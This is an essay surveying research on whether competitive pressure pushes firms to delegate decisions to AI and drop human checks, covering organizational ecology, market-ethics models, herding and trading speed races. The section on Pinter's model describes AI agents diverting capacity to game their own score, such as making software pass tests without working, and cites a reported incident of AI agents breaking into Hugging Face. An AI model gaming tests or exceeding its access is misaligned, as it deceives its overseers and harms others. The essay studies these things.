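The example holds the cautious firms' failure rate fixed, but that rate could rise as their rivals kept improving. This is called Red Queen competition, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

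Organizational ecologists looked for this process in the failure rates of Illinois banks, using a model that separated a bank's recent experience of competition from its older experience. Recent experience made banks less likely to fail, as the theory predicted, but older experience made them more likely to fail. The researchers attributed the second effect to a "competency trap", in which an organization keeps relying on skills that suited earlier conditions. Learning from rivals also harmed banks that had faced many different cohorts of them, perhaps because what worked against one cohort was wrong for the next.

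A related analysis covered the founding and growth of thousands of Illinois retail banks between 1900 and 1993. Red Queen competition helped some banks grow quickly and made it harder for new ones to enter. But competency traps seem to have eventually slowed the banks' growth and made room for new competitors.

These results are evidence that a firm that stops improving is in danger, but much weaker evidence that firms improve by supervising less. A bank could have put pressure on its rivals by judging borrowers more accurately or by cutting its checks, and we can't tell from the failure rates which happened. Competency traps could also affect firms that use AI. A firm that has learned to catch one system's typical mistakes may keep the same checks after it switches to a system that makes different ones.

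### The case that selection favors reliable performance

Hannan and Freeman drew nearly the opposite lesson from selection in a 1984 article on structural inertia. They argued that selection favors organizations that reliably deliver what they promised, on time and at the promised quality, and that can account for how they made their decisions. Customers, investors and employees may value this reliability and accountability more than efficiency. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle and kept spare aircraft to honor the promise. In June 1961 it used one to carry a single passenger, and the publicity more than made up for the loss on the flight.

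Eastern gained from keeping spare aircraft as a safety margin because its customers could see the benefit. A firm that pays people to check its AI's decisions may get no credit for it, since customers rarely learn about the errors reviewers catch.

Pressure to account for decisions is strongest where the product is risky. People want a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and Kelly and Amburgey note that proof that the doctor followed them may matter more than whether the patient fully recovers. So selection for accountability may preserve accepted procedures without keeping errors rare. A hospital could satisfy the demand for accountability by having a doctor sign all AI decisions, even if the doctor barely read them.

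An organization needs stable routines to perform consistently, and those routines make it hard to change. In Hannan and Freeman's theory, this structural inertia is therefore a side effect of qualities that help an organization survive. They expected an organization to be more likely to fail when it changed its core features, which are its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and the kinds of customers it serves. They expected changes to peripheral features to do little harm.

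Later work made the theory more formal. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) derives that more significant changes raise the risk of failure more, and that the risk grows the longer the reorganization lasts. The main theorem of *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) is that selection raises the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations. The effect is stronger when organizations are more intricate and their structure is harder to see into. In an earlier version of the theorem, the less managers can foresee a change's consequences, the more strongly selection favors organizations that resist changing.

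Companies often fail to foresee what adopting AI will require. A company that hands customer complaints to an AI system may discover only later that it also has to retrain its supervisors, rewrite its contracts and find someone who can explain a refusal to a regulator. If the theorem applies, companies that never started such a change would survive more often. But the theorem is deduced from assumptions about organizations rather than from data on them. It also describes a population that no new firms enter, so it leaves out start-ups that use AI from their first day and have no old routines to disrupt.

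Most of the studies that Singh and Lumsden reviewed, however, found that young organizations fail more often than old ones, and small ones more often than large ones. People in a new organization have to learn their jobs and how to work together, while competing with firms that customers already know. New firms that run on AI may still replace older firms, but many of the new ones will fail first.

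Some cautious firms may also survive by serving a niche. Singh and Lumsden describe evidence that when a few large generalists dominate the center of a market, specialists do better at its edges. If the large firms in an industry all delegate decisions to AI, a smaller one might stay in business by serving customers who will pay for a person's judgment. Its survival would not make the industry as a whole any safer.

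### Do organizations that change fail more often?

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory using data on 136 US airlines from 1962 to 1985, 62 of which failed or merged into another company during that time. In October 1978 the government stopped controlling which airlines could operate and what they charged. If Hannan and Freeman were right, airlines that changed their strategy should have failed more often.

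Kelly and Amburgey counted four kinds of strategic change among airlines, such as when a passenger airline began to carry freight or bought businesses outside the industry. None had a statistically significant effect on an airline's chance of failure. Larger airlines failed less often, but older airlines were no less likely to fail than young ones. Deregulation did not prompt airlines to change their strategy, and they became less likely to buy or sell other businesses. Those that did change tended to repeat the kind of change they had made before. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that change may have become routine with practice.

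With only 10 to 34 changes of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Kelly and Amburgey describe mixed results from earlier research. Among California savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change were associated with more failures and five were not. Among voluntary organizations, a change of sponsor or service area raised the risk of failure, but a change of goals or structure did not. So changing a core feature is sometimes dangerous, but researchers have not found that it generally is.

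The airline study also did not cover changes in goals, authority or technology, and delegation to AI can change the last two, depending on the decision. When an insurer lets AI decide which claims to pay, it transfers authority over the main thing its customers pay for. A furniture maker that lets AI approve travel expenses has changed something peripheral to its business. Hannan and Freeman's theory gives only the insurer a reason to hesitate. The furniture maker also has less to lose from an error, so the safest decisions to delegate may often be the easiest to change as well.

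Firms that have survived tough competition may overestimate how much change they can handle. Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, argue that competition adapts a firm to its current market, which makes moving into a new one more dangerous. They also argue that the firm's managers take past success as evidence that they are good at change, so they are especially likely to try. They tested this on the US computer industry, using models in which a firm's chance of survival depends on the competition it has already been through, and found support for both parts of the argument.

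The computer firms were entering new markets, whereas a firm that delegates decisions to AI within its usual business may run less risk because it knows its customers. But it may know little about how AI fails. If its managers take past victories over rivals as evidence that they can also handle AI, they may delegate too early even though no rival has forced them to.

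## The case that markets punish unreliable automation

In the arguments so far, a cautious firm loses customers or profit to less careful rivals. But the harder firms compete, the less each earns on a sale, so losing a customer also costs less. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, used this point to challenge the belief that competition makes firms less ethical. Their "irrelevance result", which is about markets in general rather than AI, shows that under certain assumptions the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves.

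### Why the two effects cancel

Suppose a courier company delivers 1,000 parcels a day on routes that an AI system plans. Its staff check the routes to protect other road users. The checks cost almost nothing, but they delay each parcel, and customers dislike the delay as much as paying 10 cents more. The owner earns nothing from the checks but would give up 12 cents a parcel to keep road users safe.

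If competition is weak, the company might earn $20 on each parcel and lose five parcels a day because of the delay, so the checks cost it $100 a day. If competition is strong, it might lose 50 parcels a day to the same delay but earn only $2 on each, so the checks still cost it $100 a day. The owner values the checks at $120 a day in both markets, so the owner keeps them.

The two costs match because the company sets its own price. Raising the price by 10 cents would bring in about $100 more from the customers who stayed. The company would raise its price if losing the other customers cost less than that, and lower it if losing them cost more, so it settles on a price at which losing them costs about $100, however strong the competition.

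Dewatripont and Tirole prove this more generally. In their model, each firm chooses a price *p* and a level of ethical conduct *a*. Four other quantities matter:

- *c*(*a*) is the cost of producing one unit.
- *φ*(*a*) is how much the firm's conduct bothers a customer, in money. It falls as conduct improves if customers like good conduct.
- *W*(*a*) is the benefit of the firm's conduct to society, per unit sold.
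- *α* is how much the owner cares about that benefit compared with profit.

Customers compare firms by *p* + *φ*(*a*), the price plus the bother. A firm can therefore improve its conduct and adjust its price by just enough to keep the same customers. On each unit, the owner gains *αW*(*a*) and pays *c*(*a*) + *φ*(*a*). The firm keeps improving its conduct until one more small step would gain as much as it costs:

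*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The primes mark the change from a small step. The equation does not include the number of customers or how readily they switch, so neither affects what the firm does.

Firms may still behave badly under this result, because an owner who cares only about profit (*α* = 0) is only as careful as customers will pay for, with or without rivals. Some experimental evidence supports the result. In a study by Bartling, Weber and Yao that Dewatripont and Tirole describe, sellers chose between a costly clean product and a cheap polluting one, and stronger competition did not make them care less about the people harmed by the pollution.

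### Fixed prices and thin profits

The proof relies on the assumptions that owners care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, that firms are free to change their prices, and that the cost of good conduct is proportional to output.

Some prices are fixed, such as doctors' fees in some health systems. Suppose a regulator fixed the courier's price so that it earned $20 a parcel even under strong competition. The delay would lose the company 50 parcels a day at $20 each, or $1,000, and the owner would drop the checks. But if customers liked the checks as much as a 10-cent discount, the company would gain $1,000 a day from them. When prices are fixed, competition therefore makes firms give customers more of what they want, whether that is care or speed.

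Dewatripont and Tirole liken this case to an experiment in which people could give up 10 euros to save a mouse. Many more kept the money when the mouse would survive only if seven other people also gave up theirs. A manager who thinks a rival will cause the harm anyway may reason the same way.

A firm also can't sell below cost for long. Suppose the courier has a rival that makes no checks because its owner cares only about profit. To match the rival's offer, the careful courier has to charge 10 cents less. It can afford to when it earns $2 a parcel, but not when competition has cut its profit to 5 cents. In that case it has to drop the checks or close, much as Shleifer argued. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when customers prefer lax conduct and competition becomes extreme, all firms end up behaving like the least scrupulous profit-seeking one. A single such firm can lower standards across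 a whole industry of nonprofits.

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, think this exception greatly limits what the irrelevance result can show about real economies. They find that even when customers value good conduct, an owner's scruples can matter less as competition grows, until only the customers' wishes count. They also doubt that markets fully reflect those wishes, since some people who say they care about farm animals won't pay more for better treatment.

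### If the ethical choice is to wait

Dewatripont and Tirole model the kind of choice a firm makes when it holds back an AI system until it is reliable, or has people check the system's decisions in the meantime. Their argument applies to *d*, the term in the adoption condition for the cost of being late. The earlier examples set *d* at 3 million dollars, but it depends on how many customers a late firm loses and how much profit each would have brought. Stronger competition raises the number of customers lost and lowers the profit from each, so it does not necessarily widen the trap.

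However, the cost of making sure that an AI system is reliable often does not rise in proportion to output. Thorough testing might cost $1 million whether a firm handles ten million orders or one million, or 10 cents an order for the larger firm and $1 for the smaller. If both owners would pay up to 12 cents an order to avoid harming others, only the larger firm would test. An influx of small competitors could therefore reduce testing.

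The model also leaves out timing. Firms choose their prices and conduct once, simultaneously, so none can gain by moving first. The irrelevance result is therefore a better answer to the argument that rivals turn savings into lower prices than to the argument about preemption. Even against the price argument, it holds only while careful firms can cover their costs.

### How prices can restrain an AI agent

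Dewatripont and Tirole assume that people decide how a firm behaves. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether markets can also restrain AI agents whose goals differ from their owners'.

In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to raising its own score in ways that don't help the firm, such as getting software to pass its tests without making the software work. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score, but each extra unit of diverted capacity raises the score by less than the one before. The agent stops diverting capacity when another unit would reduce profit by more than it would raise the score.

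If agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with their employees' labor, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. With useful AI work scarcer and labor cheaper, each remaining unit of that work adds more to profit. The agents value profit, so they divert less than they otherwise would, even if nobody notices the diversion. Agents that didn't value profit would lack this restraint.

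Pinter then adds a risk that all firms share. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster is to destroy part of everyone's output. Pinter's example of harm that spreads beyond one firm is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the model, a disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more, which raises the risk further.

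In one illustration, the disaster would destroy 99% of output. Three levels of diversion are then self-consistent, meaning that agents who expect a given risk divert just enough to create it. The last two columns of the table follow from Pinter's formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

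The middle level, 35%, is unstable. If agents kept updating their expectations, they would move toward 87% if they started by expecting slightly more diversion than 35%, and toward 3% if they started by expecting slightly less. The same firms with the same technology therefore have two stable equilibria.

In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for checks that make diversion less rewarding. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes people better off, because it reduces diversion and the shared risk without reducing output. But more checking does not always help, because it raises wages and so makes useful AI work less profitable.

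Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to estimate realistic values of the main quantities for 10,000 imaginary software firms. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, with agents diverting between 1% and 7% of capacity and a yearly chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%.

This is weak evidence about real firms. The AI models were guessing, and their agreement adds little evidence because they probably learned from much of the same text. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion was largely an input, since the questions were about how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Adding the risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. In two of the 36 scenarios the AI models also supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%. The exercise shows how to put numbers into the model, but we can't use it to determine which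 equilibrium real firms are in.

### What a reputation is worth

Customers can punish a careless firm by leaving. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, customers can't judge a product's quality before buying it, and no court enforces the seller's promises. A firm that cheats makes extra profit once, but every customer then finds out and never again trusts it to supply high quality.

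Even the threat of losing customers does not deter a firm from cheating if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it earns nothing from future sales. The threat works only if customers pay enough above the competitive price to make the firm's future profits worth more than the gain from cheating. Thin profits therefore give a firm less reason to protect its reputation, whereas in Dewatripont and Tirole's model they reduce the profit a firm gives up by acting on its scruples.

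The profit needed to deter a firm from secretly delegating a decision to an unreliable AI system depends on how customers find out. Suppose the firm could save $2 million a year by doing this, but all its customers would find out and leave after a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $1 a year forever is worth $20 today, so a profit of just over $100,000 a year is worth slightly more than $2 million and would be enough to deter the firm.

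But customers may notice nothing until there is a serious error. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the firm gains $2 million each year and takes a 1% risk of losing its future profits. Those profits would have to be worth $200 million, or $10 million a year, to deter the firm. Reputation is therefore much better at preventing frequent, visible failures than rare ones.

Lawsuits have a similar limit, because the owners of a limited company can't lose more than the company is worth. For the $50 million firm in the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of a ruinous error costs the owners only $500,000 a year on average, however much harm the error does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Dewatripont and Tirole also list limited liability among the reasons the law doesn't make firms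 pay for all the harm they do to others. Strong competition can make the problem worse by reducing what a company is worth.

Customers may also be unable to tell which firms are careful. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, change one assumption in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, so that customers see only the average conduct of an industry. One firm's good conduct then raises what customers will pay every firm. If customers would pay 10 cents more for reliable service, being reliable earns a monopolist an extra 10 cents a sale but each of ten firms only 1 cent, so firms take less care as the number of competitors grows. If customers prefer lax conduct, more competitors lead to more care, because each firm gets only part of the reward for being lax.

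Competition's effect on care depends on whether customers blame the right firm. Dewatripont and Tirole also consider customers who sometimes learn what a particular firm has done, perhaps through a scandal. If those customers value good conduct, firms take less care than they would if customers always knew, but the strength of competition still has no effect on care. In Baland and Ferroni's version, competition reduces care because customers can't tell the firms apart. An independent label or certificate could help them tell, if they trusted it.

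### How Cruise lost its business

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, was punished severely. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its first account. Cruise later admitted to giving federal regulators a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

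Cruise was losing money, so most of its value lay in profits it hoped to make later. The suspension threatened those profits, much as departing customers do in Klein and Leffler's model, except that the threat came from a regulator. The regulator also punished Cruise partly for what the company told officials after the crash, not only for unreliable driving.

General Motors gave other reasons for leaving the robotaxi business, including the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the crash does not fully explain the decision. The crash was also unusually hard to hide, because it injured someone on a public street and the car's cameras recorded it. If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never know that AI made the decision. Cruise is therefore good evidence that a firm can lose its business over a visible failure, but we can learn little from it about failures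 that nobody sees.

### Does the need for safety slow adoption?

If firms expect heavy losses from errors, they should be slowest to adopt AI where errors are most dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) argues that AI does spread slowly in safety-critical work. It distinguishes four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption by individual people and firms, and diffusion through society. Diffusion may require changes to organizations, laws and social norms, so AI can spread slowly even when the methods improve quickly.

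Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving rapidly. An article in Prospect describes two of their reasons. Hospitals have tried using AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but these systems have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have taken far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road.

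The 2026 surveys don't show whether they are right. Plumb's survey suggests that firms are rapidly adopting automated software changes, but a firm can often undo a bad change in minutes, so this is not a good test of what happens in safety-critical work. A better test would be how many hospitals or transport companies let AI decisions take effect without a person's approval, which surveys of general AI use don't measure.

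Even if an industry takes 30 years to switch to AI, some of its firms may delegate decisions long before their systems are ready. The failures of the sepsis systems give other hospitals a reason to wait, but some of those failures came to light only after hospitals had started using the systems. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay is due to markets. Robotaxi companies in California need permits, so the state can slow them down even when their customers and investors want them to go faster.

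## The case that firms copy one another without being forced

A firm that could safely wait may still hurry because its managers believe everyone else is adopting AI. Some sociologists and economists think such beliefs explain much of what firms adopt. In their view, managers copy other firms when they can't tell what works, or when boards and investors judge them by what other firms do. A firm may then lose almost nothing by adopting late, even if its managers think it would lose a lot.

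### How copying spreads

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The iron cage revisited*, thought that competition had become less important than three other processes in making organizations in the same field alike. In the coercive process, an organization gives in to those it depends on, such as a government. In the normative process, managers with the same professional training bring the same ideas of good practice to each employer. In the mimetic process, an organization that is unsure what to do copies others. The mimetic process fits AI adoption well, because few firms know how often a system will fail in their own work.

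*Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, 1993) models how copying can spread through an industry. In an invented example, ten insurers are deciding whether to let AI settle claims. One expects to gain from it, and the other nine expect to lose $100,000, $200,000 and so on up to $900,000, but none of them is sure. Each time an insurer adopts it, the others become willing to accept a further $110,000 in expected losses to avoid being left out.

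The first insurer adopts. The rest would now accept a loss of $110,000, so the one that expects to lose $100,000 adopts too. That raises the acceptable loss to $220,000, so the insurer that expects to lose $200,000 also adopts. Eventually all ten adopt, although nine of them expect to lose a combined $4.5 million. But if the insurer that expected to lose $200,000 had expected to lose $250,000, only two would have adopted. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf likewise found that small differences between industries can determine whether a bandwagon starts and how far it goes.

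They distinguished institutional pressure, where a firm fears looking different from the many that have adopted an innovation, from competitive pressure, where it fears below-average results if the innovation works for everyone else. The second fear overlaps with real rivalry, since a firm may reasonably accept a small expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin.

These results come from simulations. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) describes a real case, quality circles, in which groups of workers meet to solve production problems. They spread widely through US firms in the 1980s, though their value was doubtful. The paper also describes research on companies that reorganized into separate divisions. From the 1940s to the 1960s, companies with several lines of business, which had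 the most use for divisions, were more likely to reorganize this way. After that, the link disappeared, which suggests that later adopters had other reasons.

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* tested whether firms copy one another when choosing an investment bank to advise on an acquisition, using 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Uncertainty made firms more likely to copy common choices, but no more likely to copy choices that had turned out well.

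Copying can be sensible for each firm and still mislead a whole industry. Suppose each insurer runs a trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and sees what earlier insurers chose but not their results. If the first two adopt, a third should adopt even if its own trial went badly, because the two good results implied by their choices outweigh its one bad result. Every later insurer should do the same, so a hundred adoptions may rest on two trials. If the system is bad, there is a 9% chance that both trials were wrong.

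### Why managers may prefer to fail together

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In the model, able managers tend to receive the same information, so a manager who agrees with others looks able. Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed that managers in this model would usually copy each other even without that assumption.

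Blame can have the same effect, even when the firm has lost no customers. Suppose that a manager thinks an AI system has a 30% chance of paying off, and that all the firm's rivals are adopting it. A manager who waits has a 50% chance of losing the job if the system pays off, while one who adopts has a 10% chance if it fails for everyone. Waiting therefore carries a 15% risk to the manager's job and adopting a 7% risk, so the manager adopts a system that will probably fail. Now suppose that no rival is adopting, and that a manager whose firm fails alone has a 60% chance of losing the job. Adopting would then carry a 42% risk, and the manager would wait.

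Shareholders can also push managers toward the popular choice. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) showed that managers who care about the current share price may do what the stock market expects, even when they have better information than the market does.

Some evidence suggests that executives feel this kind of pressure. In a BCG survey, half of chief executives said their job stability depended on getting AI right by 2026. More than half of the other executives thought the chief executive or board should resign if a poor AI strategy lost the company market share, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). But neither question made the comparison that matters here, between failing alone and failing alongside everyone else.

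Some of the pressure comes from boards. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026. About 60% of the chief executives agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation." Board members who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. This fits the idea that people copy more when they know less, but it could also be that companies that really had fallen behind gave their boards little chance to learn about AI.

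### What chief executives say about falling behind

The surveys in the table come from IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) and Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*. Each company commissioned or ran its own survey, and all four sell AI-related products or advice.

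| Company | Chief executives surveyed | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2,000 in 33 countries, February to April 2025 | Whether the risk of falling behind drives investment in "some technologies" before their value is clear | 64% agreed |
| BCG | 640 across 16 markets, published January 2026 | "Which of the following best reflects how you feel about investing in AI?" | "Pressured to act or risk falling behind": 26% in the UK, 23% in the US, 3% in India |
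| Dataiku | 900 in eight countries, February to March 2026 | Whether they worry more about over-investing with no clear market leader, or under-investing while they wait for one | 65% over-investing |
| Cisco | 2,500 in 23 countries | Whether the business is missing opportunities because it invests too little | 65% feared so |

The answers depend heavily on the question. In India, 69% of chief executives agreed with IBM's statement, according to IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*, while only 3% chose BCG's description of pressure. IBM's statement covered any technology, and even an executive confident in AI could agree with it. BCG asked executives to pick the one description that fitted best, and most in India picked confidence that AI would pay off. BCG also surveyed only about 40 chief executives per market on average, so its national figures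 are rough.

IBM's 64% figure is therefore poor evidence that most firms have to adopt AI early. Only 37% of the same executives thought being "fast and wrong" was better than being "right and slow" when adopting technology. Many who feel pressure to spend may still refuse to let an unreliable system act alone. In Dataiku's survey, 51% required human approval for business-critical decisions.

### Firms that have pulled back

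If firms can delegate less without suffering for it, their rivals were probably not forcing them to delegate. There is some sign that firms are delegating less. Plumb reported that the share letting agents change live systems without human review, or preparing to, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

The technology news site VentureBeat ran this survey itself. The 140 respondents in August were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they were a separate group from the July respondents. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but that does not explain the drop, because the share also fell among people with the final say, from 88% to 61%.

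The July share may have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put it at 66% in an earlier round covering 157 enterprises, though that round may have included firms without agents. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of firms that fully trusted automated checks nearly tripled between June and July, but that agents that had passed the checks still failed customers as often as before.

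Plumb notes that the survey does not establish why firms became more cautious in August. They may have learned from the July break-in at Hugging Face that agents were riskier than they had thought. Managers may also have used the break-in as an excuse to stop projects they already doubted. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep bad projects going to protect their reputations. When a public shock forces a few to give up, many others do too, because quitting no longer makes them stand out.

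Other reports from the fall of 2026 describe firms limiting what agents may do. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that companies are restricting which systems agents can reach and deciding when a person must step in. It cites a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that companies including Adobe and Salesforce are finding agents worthwhile when firms use fewer of them, for more specific jobs.

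Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, writes that 88% of AI trials at the research firm Wood Mackenzie never reached widespread use.

But firms that were forced to delegate might also retreat. Under the adoption condition, a firm waits once it thinks errors are likely enough, even if its rivals go ahead. And if a whole industry retreats together, no firm falls behind its rivals. Better evidence would be a firm that kept human approval for several years while its rivals dropped it, and lost nothing.

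### Telling imitation from necessity

If competition forces firms to adopt AI, those that wait should lose customers or earn less on each sale compared with similar firms that adopt sooner. The firms have to be similar because a badly run company may adopt late and also lose customers for reasons unrelated to the delay. Outside stock trading, where researchers have measured what slow firms lose, the evidence is mostly indirect.

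AB magazine's *CEO confidence slides* reports that 56% of the more than 4,000 chief executives surveyed by the accounting and consulting firm PwC said AI had brought neither lower costs nor higher revenue. A rival that has gained nothing from AI has no savings to turn into lower prices, so most firms that waited had probably lost little by then. But 12% reported both, and PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) describes companies that have scaled AI on strong foundations as "pulling ahead". A firm that competes with one of these companies may have more to fear.

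Early results can also understate what a firm loses by waiting. In a speech reported by CIO Dive, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr described evidence that manufacturers tend to lose money just after adopting a technology and gain more later. If AI follows that pattern, a firm that waits could do better than early adopters for a few years and then fall behind them.

Another test is whether firms with little competition adopt AI just as fast. BCG's figures on planned AI spending provide a rough check. Energy companies and utilities, many of which have few or no local rivals, planned to raise spending from 0.6% of revenue in 2025 to 1.9% in 2026. Government and education bodies planned an increase from 0.9% to 1.5%. A group covering manufacturing, transport, farming and real estate, much of it highly competitive, planned an increase from only 0.7% to 0.8%.

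So rivalry is not the only reason organizations spend on AI. But the figures don't show that the utilities are copying anyone, since AI may save them more money. They also measure spending, and a utility can spend heavily on AI that only gives advice. Lorica describes Duke Energy, a US utility, using agents to coordinate grid-planning simulations while engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank, which has many competitors, also leaves people responsible for the final analysis in its credit reports.

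### How belief in a race can create one

Even if a race starts with a mistake, the cost of dropping out can become real. In the first two-firm example, adopting paid 1 million dollars more than waiting whatever the rival did, so a firm's beliefs about its rival made no difference. Suppose instead that a firm that adopts alone still takes 3 million from its rival, but has to spend all of it on the discounts and advertising needed to win the rival's customers. Adopting now leaves a firm 2 million worse off whatever its rival does. Waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits, but 3 million if the rival adopts.

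A firm should therefore adopt if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will adopt. If both firms think so, both adopt and lose 2 million each. Each was right about the other, and either would have lost more by waiting while the other adopted. This is forced adoption, even if the firms' beliefs came from a misleading news story.

Many executives hold beliefs that could start such a race. In Dataiku's survey, 56% said their competitors had stronger AI strategies. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), 64% said they would have to take more risk than their competitors to keep an advantage. If rivals all act on that belief, they all take more risk and none gets ahead. A firm with no plans for AI can also suffer real harm if investors refuse to fund it.

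A race of this kind is easier to stop than a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would rather wait if its rival did, so if both had reliable news that the other was waiting, neither would adopt. But companies tend to publicize their AI launches more than their decisions to wait, so managers may rarely get that news.

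## What it costs to be slow: evidence from algorithmic trading

For many years, trading firms have let software buy and sell shares without human approval. If a person had to approve each order, a rival would take the trade before that person had finished reading it. So if waiting ruins firms in any industry, it should do so in this one. Researchers can also work out what a slow firm loses, because exchanges' computers log which firm sent its order first, to the millionth of a second.

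### How fast traders pick off slow ones

Many trading firms earn money by quoting, or offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose a share is worth £10, and a firm offers to buy it at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. The firm makes about 1p on each share it trades with ordinary investors. Then the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01, while faster rivals send orders to buy at that price.

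The exchange handles these messages in the order they arrive. If the firm offered 1,000 shares and a rival's order gets there first, the firm sells them for £40 less than they are worth. It then has to trade 4,000 shares with ordinary investors to earn the money back. Traders call the rival's tactic sniping, or latency arbitrage.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the design of exchanges. Even if every firm saw the news at the same time and had the same equipment, the exchange would still process one message before the others, and the firm that sent it would make the profit. So a firm always gains by being slightly faster than its rivals, however fast they already are.

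"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) estimates that firms could make about $75 million a year by exploiting brief price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed without increasing the total profit available, as in Red Queen competition.

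### What the races are worth

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 days in the fall of 2015. The messages include attempts to trade or cancel that came too late.

Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, which added up to about £60 million a year in the UK. They put the worldwide total at around $5 billion a year, though they had to extrapolate from nine weeks of trading in one city. Other ways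 of defining a race gave totals between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion.

Six firms won 82% of the races. The other firms did only about 20% of the sniping but had posted 58%, by value, of the quotes that snipers hit. So slower firms lose money in races, but Aquilina and colleagues show that, in theory, a slow firm can lose every race and still break even.

In this example, which uses invented figures, five fast firms are equally likely to win any race. A firm loses £40 if its outdated quote is still there when a rival's order arrives. The table gives a firm's average result per race, including what it earns from ordinary investors between races.

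| Firm | Ordinary trades | Race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast firm that quotes | +£40 | −£32 | +£8 |
| Fast firm that only snipes | 0 | +£8 | +£8 |
| Slow firm that quotes | +£40 | −£40 | 0 |

When a fast firm posts quotes, it cancels them in time in one race out of five, so it loses £32 on average. It could make £8 by sniping instead, so it will quote only if ordinary trades bring in at least £40, which is just enough to cover the slow firm's losses. The slow firm misses out on the £8 but stays in business, because investors pay for the sniping through wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost to investors by 17%.

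### Can a slow firm survive?

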